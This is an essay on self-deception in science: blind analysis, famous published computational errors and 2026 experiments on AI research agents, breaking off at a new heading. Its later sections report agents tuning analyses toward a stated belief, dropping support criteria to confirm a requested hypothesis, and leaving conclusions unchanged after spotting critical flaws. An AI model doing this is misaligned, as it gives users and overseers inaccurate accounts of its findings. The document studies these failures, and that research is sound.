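# Scientific safeguards against self-deception and their use in AI research agents

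## How researchers come to believe their own errors

Self-deception in research is the unintended steering of a study towards the result that the researcher expects or wants. Unlike in fraud, the researcher believes the result. Scientists have developed several safeguards against it: writing down an analysis before seeing the outcome, hiding the answer from themselves while they work, keeping some data out of reach, planting artificial effects to see whether their methods find them, and asking colleagues or rivals to attack the work. Different fields adopted these at different times. In most large clinical trials, neither the patients nor the staff who give the drug know who receives it. For most of their history, nuclear and particle physicists could see the answer while they analysed the data, as Klein and Roodman recount in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*.

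AI systems now do research too, so the question of how researchers come to believe their own errors also applies to them. A research agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out research steps, such as writing code, running experiments and reporting results. It is usually built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text and code. Because a research agent may work with little supervision, the safeguards that protect its results from its own errors have to be part of its workflow.

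### What a research agent does between question and report

A research agent starts from a question, or only a topic, and produces a written report. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide this process into six stages: planning, literature search, execution, analysis, writing, and the agent's review of its own report. The 800 runs they collected averaged about 92 steps each. Many such steps involve a small decision that nobody checks, such as which rows to drop, which baseline to compare against, or whether to recheck a strange number.

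*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes one such system, the AI Scientist. It proposes ideas, discards those too close to existing papers, and then builds a tree of experiments in which every node is a version of the code. If a version crashes, the system labels it buggy and may later try to repair it. If the version runs, a second model checks its plots for faults such as missing legends or misleading graphics, and the system also labels the version buggy if there are any. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising version for the next stage to build on.

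The system in this design repairs code mainly when there is a visible problem, such as a crash or a spoiled plot. Another model comments on the code, but a version with a wrong sign can still be labeled as working if the error causes neither problem. The system also chooses among versions after seeing how well each performed. Human researchers often work this way, and most of the literature on self-deception is about what goes wrong when they do.

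### Slips, tuned choices and shared assumptions

A slip is an unintended fault in code or data that its author would admit on seeing it, such as a wrong unit, a duplicated row or a logarithm to the wrong base. Data leakage is an example from machine learning. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) checks AI research systems for it by looking at whether they used test data in training, feature extraction or tuning. Test data should be used only once, after training has ended.

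Most analyses leave a range of defensible options that can change the result, which statisticians call analytic flexibility. A researcher makes a tuned choice by picking among these options with the result in view. The error is in how the option was picked, so the chosen analysis has no visible fault. The best-known form is p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* describes a version for AI systems called metric misuse, in which the system reports the measures that make a result look better instead of those that fit the research goal. A reader of the final report can hardly detect a tuned choice, because the report shows one reasonable analysis and leaves out the others.

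Researchers can also miss an error because they all share a false assumption. In the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider near Geneva, physicists measured the mass of a particle called the Z boson without suspecting that local trains were disturbing the measurement. Current leaking from the electric railway flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and altered its magnetic field, as Bailey (2016) recounts in *Not Normal*, a study of 41,000 scientific measurements. A colleague who reanalysed the same data with a separate program would have reproduced the error. This is a common-cause error, one that several checkers miss because they share a method, an assumption or a model.

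The categories overlap in practice. The number of slips left in a piece of work depends on when its author stops looking for them, and the result can influence that decision.

### Three routes from expectation to result

Klein and Roodman describe three ways a physicist's expectations can bias a measurement. They distinguish these biases from instrument errors, which a physicist can estimate and include in the stated uncertainty. Nobody can estimate the size of an experimenter's bias, so they think the only remedy is a method that prevents or suppresses it.

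Researchers can mislead themselves when they tune the rules for selecting data. A particle detector records many events, of which only a few could be interesting. Physicists isolate these with requirements known as cuts, such as a minimum energy or a sufficiently good track fit. The value of a cut is often arbitrary within a wide range because the sensitivity of the measurement hardly changes across it, but the numerical result changes by amounts comparable to the statistical uncertainty. A physicist who watches the result while setting the cut can therefore drift towards the value that gives the best-looking result.

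Klein and Roodman work out how large the effect could be. Suppose that N events lie in the region where a new particle would show up, and that all of them are background, meaning ordinary events that only resemble the signal. Each cut i has a true acceptance Aᵢ, the fraction of events it would pass in an unlimited data set. In the data at hand the tuned cut passes a slightly larger fraction, A′ᵢ. The apparent significance S, which is the excess of events divided by the square root of the expected background, is then

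S = (∏ A′ᵢ/Aᵢ − 1) × √(N × ∏ Aᵢ)

where ∏ stands for the product over all cuts. Take N = 2,500 and ten cuts that each truly accept 0.9 of the events. The product of the acceptances is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, so the physicist should expect about 872 background events to survive, and the square root of 872 is about 29.5. Now let each cut pass just 1% more than it should. The ratio multiplies up to 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.105, so about 963 events survive, 91 too many. The significance comes to 0.105 × 29.5, or about 3.1 standard deviations (3.1 "sigma"). Chance alone produces an upward fluctuation of 3 sigma roughly once in 740 tries, and here it has come out of data with no signal in them at all.

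A bias of 1% in every cut is hard to reach, as Klein and Roodman acknowledge. In the example, the number of events accepted by the first cut varies by only about 0.7% by chance, so the physicist would need to tune hard, start from a lucky upward fluctuation, or be working where small shifts of a cut move many events. More data would not remove the problem. In a larger sample, the factor √N makes the same percentage bias look more significant, but the chance fluctuations that tuning exploits shrink at the same rate, so the two effects roughly cancel.

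A simulation that the physicist Oser (2010) presented in *Blind Analyses*, a lecture at the University of British Columbia, gives a more realistic figure. An imaginary student has about 2,500 events and ten cuts. Theory recommends a value near 0.9 for each cut but cannot be more precise, so the student scans each one between 0.88 and 0.92, which is within the recommended range, and keeps the value that gives the strongest signal. Over 1,000 simulated data sets containing only background, this procedure produced an average significance of 1.1 sigma, when the unbiased average is zero, and raised the chance of a 3-sigma result from 0.2% to 4.5%. The typical false signal is therefore much weaker than in the worked formula, but 3-sigma results appear about twenty times as often as they should.

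Researchers can deceive themselves more crudely in searches for rare processes, where a handful of events decides the outcome and a physicist can look at each one. Almost every event has something odd about it, so a physicist can discard an unwanted event as background and overlook the same oddity in an event they would like to keep. Removing events makes an upper limit look stricter than it should be, and keeping them can create a false discovery. Oser gives a larger-scale example from the 1960s, when physicists reported with high significance that the mass peak of a particle called the A2 meson was split in two, and theorists tried to explain why. The analysis had discarded whole runs in which the split did not appear. The detector was so complex that physicists could always find some technical reason to discard a run.

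The last route is what Klein and Roodman call stopping bias, which means searching for errors only until the result looks right. Experimenters have to decide for themselves when an analysis is complete, and it feels complete when the result matches what they expected. Klein and Roodman think this is probably the most common bias in their field. It can occur even when nobody tunes cuts or picks events to favor a result, and when every correction fixes a real error.

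### Why errors survive in expected results

Scientists check a surprising result harder than an expected one. Edge's *Blind Analysis*, a short essay on the practice in physics, points out that this exposes errors in surprising results but leaves errors in expected results hidden. Oser gives the example of a physicist who gets a very strange answer, spends two days on the code, and finds and fixes a bug, after which the measurement agrees with the prediction. If the first answer had agreed, the physicist would probably not have found the bug.

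A hypothetical example shows how honest corrections can lead to a wrong value. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 105 and the accepted value is 100. The analysis contains two errors, one that adds 4 and one that subtracts 5, so the first result is 104. The researcher thinks this looks too high, searches for a mistake, and finds and removes the error that adds 4. The result is now exactly 100, so the researcher stops searching. The other error remains, and the corrected result is further from the true value than the first one was.

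Early in the twentieth century, Nichols and Hull made the first quantitative measurement of the pressure of light and found agreement with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Later physicists found that the calculations used a wrong value for a physical constant, logarithms to base ten where the formula needed base e, and several incorrect units. Correcting these mistakes raised the deviation from theory to 10%. Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, suggests that Nichols and Hull would have rechecked their calculations if the mistakes had pushed the answer away from the theory. That is a guess about two people's behaviour, but Jeng also cites broader evidence from a 1978 review by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal of 21 studies in which a machine had recorded the same responses as a human observer. In roughly 140,000 observations by more than 300 people, about two-thirds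 of the recording errors favoured the observer's own hypothesis. Without bias, half would have.

Scientists are right not to treat all results alike, because prior knowledge is usually a good guide to where the mistakes are. In 1929 the American physicist Raymond Birge compiled the best values of the fundamental constants, including the speed of light. Two of the three good measurements of it agreed, at 299,796 and 299,790 km/s. The third gave 299,700 km/s, with a stated error of 30 km/s. As Grégis (2018) describes in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, Birge set the third value aside, citing both uncertainties in its theory and its disagreement with the others. The exact value today is 299,792.458 km/s (Beauchemin and Staley 2026, *Uncertainty*), so Birge was right. But a result selected using prior knowledge no longer counts as independent support for that knowledge.

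### What old measurements show

If experimenters stop looking for errors once their result is close to the accepted value, new measurements should lie closer to earlier ones than to the truth. The standard example is the speed of light, for which four measurements from 1930 to 1940 agreed with one another but were about 17 km/s too low. Reviewing them in 1957, Birge suspected that an investigator looks for sources of error and "continues to search until he gets a result close to the accepted value". Jeng describes a longer record in which values twice clustered for years and then jumped to a new cluster, often by many times their stated uncertainty. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) attributes the speed-of-light pattern largely to peer pressure, but gives more weight to the discovery of systematic errors in the case of Hubble's constant, which measures the expansion of the universe.

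Birge's 1929 value for the speed of light was 299,796 km/s, less than 4 km/s from the true value. Measurements over the following decade were some 20 km/s lower. A wish to match the accepted value cannot easily explain that shift, but it may explain why the later low results agreed with the earlier low ones.

Klein and Roodman made a broader check on four quantities from particle physics: the lifetimes of the neutron and the short-lived kaon, the mass of the Lambda particle, and a ratio that describes how neutrons decay. They compared each measurement with the average published at the time, excluding that measurement, and then with the average accepted in 2004. For the comparisons they used χ² (chi-squared), which adds up the squared distances between the measurements and a reference value, with each distance in units of the stated uncertainty. If the measurements scatter around the reference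 by chance alone, χ² should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of measurements.

| Reference value | χ² | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Average at the time of each measurement | 131.2 | 83 |
| Final average | 249.7 | about 82 |

The measurements are closer to the values physicists accepted at the time than to the values later found to be correct. They do not fit the earlier averages well either, since a chi-squared of 131 is clearly too large for 83 degrees of freedom, so physicists were not simply reproducing the accepted values. Klein and Roodman call the effect "not striking" and note that they chose the four quantities themselves, which may have introduced bias.

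Klein and Roodman also give other explanations for the clustering. Experimenters in the same period may have used the same techniques and neglected the same systematic effects. Or they may all have lacked a physical correction, discovered only later, that would have moved every value towards the modern one. Either shared false assumption would produce the same clustering without any stopping bias. Klein and Roodman also mention sets of results that agree too well, but only one of their two examples is unusual. The measured lifetimes of the B meson have a χ² of 4.5 for 13 degrees of freedom, and a value that low would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The other example, a fit to solar neutrino data with a χ² of 70.2 for 81 degrees of freedom, is quite ordinary.

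More data have not settled whether expectations bias published measurements. Bailey found that physics measurements of the same quantity agree better when they are published closer together, but concluded only that either expectations or shared methods must be responsible. Medical studies showed no such pattern. Bailey also examined comparisons in which many laboratories measure the same sample without knowing the expected value or one another's results. Pairs of results differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty in 12% of cases, against 2.4% in particle physics. This difference would be expected if researchers who know the "right" answer are less likely to publish outliers. But the laboratory comparisons cover different kinds of measurement, from food testing to toxicology, and medical studies, where researchers do have prior expectations, have a similarly low rate of 2%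 even though their results do not cluster in time.

Jeng retells the episode that best separates the effect of expectation from that of shared method. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured a number that relates the magnetism of iron to the rotation of its electrons. Their model predicted 1, and they obtained 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2. Around the same time, the American physicist Samuel Barnett independently found 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. It is hard to explain this change except by Barnett's new expectation, though one episode cannot show how common the effect is.

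### Which errors each safeguard can reach

The historical record often doesn't show whether expectation or a shared mistake misled researchers, so it matters that the safeguards don't all address the same cause of error. The table shows what each safeguard mainly addresses, assuming people carry it out properly.

| Safeguard | What researchers do | Errors it can reach | Errors it tends to leave |
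|---|---|---|---|
| Written analysis plan | Fix and date their hypotheses and methods before seeing results | Tuned choices | Slips in carrying out the plan, assumptions built into it |
| Blind analysis | Hide the answer until they have settled the method | Tuned choices, stopping bias | Faulty instruments, shared assumptions |
| Sealed test data | Keep data apart and allow only a few queries | Choices tuned to the development data | Faults common to both sets of data |
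| Planted signals | Insert an artificial effect of known size | Slips that hide or distort an effect | Errors that affect only real signals |
| Independent reanalysis | Give the same data to other analysts | Slips in code and calculation | Faults in the data, assumptions in common |
| Layered review | Pass the work through several groups before release | Slips and choices that the record shows | Whatever the record omits |
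| Red team | Appoint people to find what is wrong | Slips, tuned choices, some assumptions | Assumptions the attackers also hold |
| Adversarial collaboration | Agree with rivals in advance on a test and its meaning | Assumptions on which the rivals differ | Assumptions on which they agree |

Written plans and blinding are the safeguards that overlap most. *Flexible Yet Fair* credits both with preventing the search for significance and protecting against hindsight and confirmation bias. Blinding does this by hiding how each choice affects the result, so the analyst can still adapt the method to the data. Klein and Roodman insist that blinding does nothing else. A flawed instrument still gives a flawed answer when the analyst is blinded.

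Independent reanalysis catches slips well but is weaker against stopping bias. Oser considers a case in which the first analysis is wrong and the second team considers itself finished when it reaches the same answer. The second team's expectations then lead it to repeat the first team's error, even if the two share no code. Independence is harder to judge with research agents, because two agents that run on the same language model may share its blind spots without seeing each other's work. Agents also do not always correct the errors they find. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent identified a critical flaw during its own review and reported the conclusion unchanged.

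## Computational errors that outsiders found

Nichols and Hull's wrong logarithms went unnoticed while their result agreed with theory. Programs and spreadsheets can contain similar errors, and one wrong line can alter every number that follows. In five well-documented cases since 2001, people outside the research team found such errors after publication.

### A debt threshold in a spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth falls sharply once a government's debt exceeds 90% of the country's yearly output. They calculated that across 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009, growth averaged about 3% a year when debt was between 60% and 90% of output, and −0.1% when debt was above 90%. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the work to support austerity.

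Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, recalculated the figure above the threshold as 2.2%. One formula in the original spreadsheet averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which dropped the first five countries in alphabetical order, from Australia to Denmark. Without explanation, Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and had given every country the same weight, however many years it had spent above the threshold.

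Seven countries remained above 90%, with average growth rates of 2.9% for Greece, 2.4% for both Ireland and the United Kingdom, 1.0% for Italy, 0.7% for Japan, −2.0% for the United States and −7.9% for New Zealand (miscopied from −7.6%). Their mean is −0.1%. New Zealand's figure comes from the single year 1951, yet it counts as much as 19 years of British data. Restoring its four missing years raises New Zealand's average to 2.6% and the mean to 1.4%.

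The spreadsheet error became the best-known problem, and the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) attributed the negative growth figure to it. On its own, however, the error only lowers the average from 2.2% to 1.9%, while the omitted years and the equal weighting together lower it to 0.3%. The weighting is debatable because, as Herndon and colleagues concede, 19 consecutive years in one country may not carry 19 times as much information as one year. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error and kept their weighting. In their corrected figures, median growth drops by 0.4 percentage points at the threshold, compared with 1.3 in the original paper.

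Reinhart and Rogoff's result stood for three years. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, had repeatedly failed to reproduce it from the public data, which did not show the exact series and years used. His professor Robert Pollin at first assumed that Herndon was wrong. Reinhart and Rogoff sent their working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013, and the critique appeared online 11 days later. Printing the number of observations beside each average would have exposed the error, because the formula used only 71 of the 96 country-years that Reinhart and Rogoff had counted above the threshold.

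### Proteins fitted into a mirror image

Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang and colleagues published five papers on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two bacterial proteins of a type involved in drug resistance. Crystallographers work out such structures from how a crystal scatters X-rays. The measurements come in pairs, and the small difference within each pair helps distinguish the structure from its mirror image. Chang's group converted its measurements with an in-house program that swapped the members of each pair. Jeffrey (2009) explains in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* that the swap produced a mirror-image map of the protein. The researchers then fitted a normal protein chain into this map, so essentially every atom was in the wrong place.

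Jeffrey made the same swap in two unrelated data sets and ran standard software on them. The usual quality statistics hardly changed. In a sharp map, a crystallographer would see the protein's spirals turning the wrong way, but this is very hard to see at the low resolution of the first MsbA paper. The one warning sign was a high free R factor, which measures how poorly a model fits data kept out of the fitting. Chang's group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once. That lowered the factor by seven percentage points, but Jeffrey considers the result overfitted.

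The first structure stood for five years. In 2006, Dawson and Locher published evidence that Chang's structures were wrong, as did Tate separately. Dawson and Locher had solved the structure of a related protein. Neither group used the conversion program, whose source code was unavailable. *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, in The Scientist, reports that some structural biologists had suspicions earlier and that the five papers had been cited 729 times. Converting one data set with a standard program and comparing the two outputs would have revealed the swap.

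### Reversed labels in a cancer test

In late 2006 Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University reported a way to predict which chemotherapy drug would help a patient. They chose laboratory-grown cancer cells that were especially sensitive or resistant to a drug, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and used those genes to classify patients.

Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, found that the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were reversed in the training data for the drug doxorubicin. A test built on reversed labels recommends a drug to the patients it is least likely to help. Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and some appeared under both labels. For another drug, cisplatin, the published gene list was off by one row. After shifting it back, they could reproduce 41 of its 45 entries. The other four included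 the DNA-repair genes ERCC1 and ERCC4, which the Duke researchers had cited as biological support for the test. Two of the four were not on the chip that had supplied the data.

When Baggerly and Coombes repeated the procedure without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance. They had first objected in print in 2007, and the Duke researchers had replied that their method was "reproducible and robust". Two published corrections did not fix the problems. In 2009, three years after the original paper, a trial was still using the approach to assign lung cancer patients to drugs.

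Baggerly and Coombes began checking because colleagues at their cancer centre in Houston wanted to use the test. They had public raw data but no complete scripts, so they worked out which cell lines the researchers had used by matching columns of numbers. Checking the cell lines' names would have exposed the reversed labels. Doxorubicin is also called adriamycin, and one of the cell lines labelled sensitive to it was NCI/ADR-RES, short for "adriamycin resistant".

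The US Office of Research Integrity later found that Potti had committed research misconduct, so this case is not simply an example of self-deception. But honest researchers make the same kinds of mistakes. Baggerly and Coombes describe another data set in which deleting one spreadsheet cell had misaligned the annotations for about a third of the data.

### Human DNA counted as bacteria

In March 2020 Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that 32 of 33 cancer types had a distinctive mix of microbes. Most of their classifiers, programs that identified a cancer from its microbial DNA, were 95% to 100% accurate. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, identified two errors, either of which they consider enough to invalidate the results.

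The first error was in counting microbial DNA. Poore and colleagues removed the DNA fragments that matched the human genome and compared the rest with a database of microbes. The first step missed more than a million human fragments per sample. The database did not include the human genome, and many of its draft bacterial genomes contained mislabelled human DNA, so the analysis counted human fragments as bacterial. In bladder cancer samples, the original analysis found an average of 560,000 fragments of *Streptococcus*, while Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

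The other error arose when Poore and colleagues adjusted the counts to remove differences between batches of samples, which added information about the cancer type to the data. One virus, for example, had a raw count of zero in all but one of 17,625 samples. After the adjustment, 71 of 79 adrenal tumours had the same value for it, and very few other samples had a value that low. A classifier could therefore use this value to recognise adrenal cancer, even though the virus was almost never detected in the raw data. To measure this effect, Gihawi and colleagues selected samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, replaced the zeros with the adjusted values, and ran the original code. The typical classifier still detected 94% of the tumours of its type and correctly rejected 90% of the others.

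This critique appeared three and a half years after the paper was published. The original team defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, pointing to validation in an independent group of patients. All the authors nevertheless agreed to a retraction in June 2024, by which time the paper had 610 citations, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024). At least a dozen other studies had reused the counts, as the critics note in a later recount, *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*. One of these teams reanalysed its data with updated methods, could not reproduce its own results, and withdrew its paper, as Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin report in *Retraction Note*.

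Gihawi and colleagues had the raw data, the adjusted data and the code, and one of their laboratories had developed the counting program. They became suspicious because several of the microbes that the classifiers relied on live in the ocean or in extreme environments and had never been reported in humans. The run on all-zero data would have been an easy check for the original team too.

### One country in a climate estimate

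In April 2024 Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) estimated in *Nature* that climate change would lower global income by 19% within 26 years. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces one error to the data for Uzbekistan. The data for 1995 to 1999 used market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices, and the data from 2000 onwards came from a different source, which created a false break between the two periods. The Daily Herald reported that the country's output fell by almost 90% in 2000 in the data set, while in World Bank figures its largest annual fall in four decades was 0.2%.

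The study also understated its uncertainty. It divided countries into about 20 regions each and treated those regions as independent. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country in the growth that the model left unexplained. The data therefore contained much less information than the same number of independent regions would have provided.

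Researchers still disagree about how much the errors matter. The authors' revised estimate is a loss of 17%, with a likely range of 6% to 31%, compared with 11% to 29% originally. Schötz kept their main model but allowed for correlation within countries, and found no statistically significant difference between high and low emissions before 2100, whereas in the original study the difference became significant in 2049. The authors' revision allows for correlation only between regions up to 500 km apart, and Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that it "still ignores many strong correlations". His figures support this criticism, with an average correlation of 0.66 between regions of the same country more than 1,000 km apart, but only 0.17 between closer regions in different countries.

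Both critiques appeared in August 2025, 16 months after the paper, and the authors retracted it that December. The economist Solomon Hsiang and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, found the Uzbekistan error. The study's projection of a 62% loss by 2100 had surprised them because, as Hsiang said in AFP's *Major climate GDP study under review after facing challenge*, "most people think that 20 percent is a very big number". When they removed one country at a time from the data, only removing Uzbekistan changed the result dramatically. The original team already had the data and code to run the same check.

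### What the outsiders had

Stopping bias, which depends on a result matching expectations, fits these cases only loosely. The projected climate loss for 2100 was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates, and the cancer classifiers were almost implausibly accurate. These results are better described as striking than as expected, though researchers can want a striking result as much as a confirming one. Jeffrey suspects that the potential impact of Chang's structures outweighed concern about their accuracy. Still, the critiques and retractions contain little evidence of what the researchers expected. Reinhart and Rogoff's formula dropped countries by their place in the alphabet, so nobody chose them to suit the conclusion, and expectation can at most explain why the error went uncaught.

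Outsiders could not inspect the full calculation in the three older cases. Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet was private until 2013, Chang's source code was unavailable, and the Duke researchers had not published complete scripts. It is unclear from the critiques whether co-authors or journal referees had examined any of these. Lack of access was clearly an obstacle to checking the debt paper, because the critique followed quickly once Herndon had the spreadsheet. But access was not enough to prevent errors in the two recent papers. PIK states that the climate paper and its data went through peer review before publication, but the Uzbekistan error remained.

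The outsiders also had a reason to doubt the results. Herndon could not reproduce a number, and Baggerly and Coombes were checking a test that their colleagues wanted to use. Hsiang's group expected a smaller loss, and Gihawi and colleagues knew that ocean microbes do not belong in tumours. Dawson and Locher had a structure of their own to compare. Most of these doubts rested on a fact from outside the original analysis. Such facts matter because an analysis can be wrong and still produce good statistics, as Jeffrey's experiment with the swapped measurements showed.

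Insiders could have used most of the same facts. Schötz was outside the research team but worked at its institute, PIK, as well as at the Technical University of Munich. The easy checks look more obvious now than they would have at the time, because a team that does not know where its error lies has many possible checks to choose from. Some plausible checks also fail. When Jeffrey compared part of the MsbA protein with a similar part of a protein of known structure, the wrong model matched better than the correct one in one of two cases.

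These cases cannot show that outsiders are better than insiders at finding errors. If a team catches an error before publication, there is usually no public record of it, so a collection of published errors leaves out most of the insiders' successes, as well as errors that nobody has found. Prominent papers are probably over-represented, because more people try to use them or have a reason to challenge them. Outsiders also often lack the means to check a result. Baggerly and Coombes cite a survey of 18 papers in *Nature Genetics* in which 10 were impossible to reproduce even in principle.

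A fair comparison of insiders and outsiders would need a record of the errors present before anyone checked the work, and of who caught each one. Baggerly and Coombes come closest to describing how insiders catch errors. After the Duke investigation, their group began writing reports that any member could rerun, using names instead of 0 and 1 as labels, and having senior members read each report and sometimes rerun it. They write that these changes improved reproducibility "markedly", but they do not say how many errors the changes caught.

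## Evidence that AI research agents mislead themselves in the same ways

Readers of a flawed paper can rarely find out what result the researchers expected. With AI agents, an experimenter can give them different expectations about the same data and log every analysis they try. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026. They all found that a user can steer an agent's conclusions, but their results differ on whether stating a belief is enough to do it.

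### Opposing beliefs about the same data

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs and asked them to analyse the same data. They picked four questions on which researchers disagree: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. Each agent's instructions contained a short paragraph stating its belief, followed by an order to analyse the data rigorously, but no order to p-hack or to reach a particular result.

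Twenty agents worked on each side of each question. All used Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent designed and fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, and could see all its earlier results. It then chose one of its 100 models as its headline finding.

In round 1, the two sides' average estimates were nearly identical on all four questions. The gap between them grew over the rounds, and grew again when the agents chose what to report. Both increases were substantial on every question.

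In the logs for the immigration question, two agents with opposing beliefs fitted almost the same simple regression, and both found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent pattern. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimate, and planned to adjust for them. Either response is defensible, but the agent that questioned the result was the one whose belief it contradicted, like the physicist who looks for bugs only after a strange answer. The agents also favoured different measures of immigration. Models based on the share of residents born abroad tended to give negative estimates, while models based on migration flows tended to give positive ones. The odds that a model used flows were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

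The final gap on this question was 0.020, meaning that for each percentage point added to the immigrant share of the population, the two sides' estimates of the change in welfare support differed by two percentage points. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey, the gap between those with opposing views was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. The agents' reports differed far more than the human teams' in apparent certainty, with a gap in the z statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error) of 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

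Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures across countries and years, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. A gap of 0.008 remained. Since there was no effect left to find, this gap must have come from the agents' choices. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers replaced Claude Code with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and when they told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate.

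However, the instructions made it easy for the belief to affect the results. They told the agents to "recall your perspective" in every round, and both immigration prompts told the agent to trust its own judgement about which findings were most credible. Every agent also had to try 100 varied models, which gave it 100 results to choose from. The experiment therefore shows how a belief affects agents when the instructions keep repeating it and require a wide search. An agent that reads a belief once and then does its work might behave differently. The 72% figure also does not measure how biased agents are relative to people, because the agents received strongly worded views while the human teams held whatever views they had reported in a survey.

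### What reviewers of the final report could see

Codex reviewed these reports after another agent had repaired faulty statistical inference where necessary. It read a summary of each headline analysis and judged whether it contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between the two sides. The gaps above come from only the reports that passed. People with doctoral-level training in statistics, three per analysis, also judged 40 of the analyses without knowing that an AI had produced them. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 (78%).

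Miao and colleagues conclude that the opposing results came from sound analyses, but the reviews are weak evidence for that. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and Codex matched their majority verdict on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. Two reviewers who passed analyses at random, one passing 86% and the other 78%, would also agree about 70% of the time. Some of the reports that passed may therefore contain serious errors that a reviewer missed.

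The main problem was that the summary described one analysis and left out the other 99, and better reviewers would not have solved that. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo et al., 2025) looked for this kind of after-the-fact selection in AI systems that write whole papers, and found that checkers detect such faults far better from the logs and code than from the finished paper. But developers often do not publish the logs. In a 2026 survey of 24 AI research systems, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or traces of their runs. With the code, an outsider can run the system again, but without a trace they usually cannot tell how many analyses it tried before the one it reported.

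### When the user asks for a result

A second experiment used the same survey and immigration question but reached a different answer. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each under three prompts, with newer language models than Miao and colleagues had used. The default prompt only asked the agent to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Another began by telling the agent that it believes immigration does reduce support and that it favours tougher immigration laws. The confirmatory prompt told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

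| Agent | Prompt | Estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | Runs that concluded in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Default | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Stated belief | 18.6% | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Confirmatory | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | Default | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex | Stated belief | 26.5% | 4 of 20 |
| Codex | Confirmatory | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief did not change the estimates or the verdicts by more than chance could explain. The confirmatory prompt also had little effect on the estimates, but it reversed most of Claude Code's verdicts.

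Claude Code did this mainly by leaving out the rule for what would count as support. Under the default prompt, half of its conclusions quoted such a rule from the analysis plan, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, only two of 20 did. Twelve of the 20 plans contained no rule, and at least ten of those runs concluded that the hypothesis was supported. In another run, the agent decided after seeing the results that 16 of 18 effects in the predicted direction was enough.

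Much of this is obedience, since a user who asks for the most favourable results is asking the agent to select them. The harm comes when the agent presents the selected results as a verdict on the hypothesis. Only two runs out of 20, both with the stated belief, look more like self-deception. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues describe them in an earlier version of *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*. In one, the agent wrote that it expected the hypothesis to be right and would therefore design a test more capable of detecting an effect. In the other, it used a weaker rule for declaring support than it had in the matching default run, and declared support at a p-value of exactly 0.050. The stricter rule would have led to the opposite verdict.

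In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which they nudged the agents towards a result or told them to find one. Miao and colleagues summarise this and a similar study as showing that explicit prompting could make agents inflate their estimates, while framing alone produced only modest shifts. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that framing had a weak effect, but in their experiment explicit requests changed the agents' conclusions and left the estimates almost unchanged.

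A stated belief affected Miao and colleagues' agents much more than Alizadeh and colleagues' agents, perhaps partly because the two groups measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models in a run, so an agent that picked one extreme model as its headline result would barely have moved the average. But Miao and colleagues also saw the averages drift apart before any agent had picked a headline result, so the difference in measurement cannot explain the whole gap. Their agents also received a longer statement of belief, a reminder in every round and a fixed quota of models, and they ran on different language models. The repeated reminders seem the most likely cause, but that is a guess, because neither group varied these factors one at a time.

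### Tests with a known right answer

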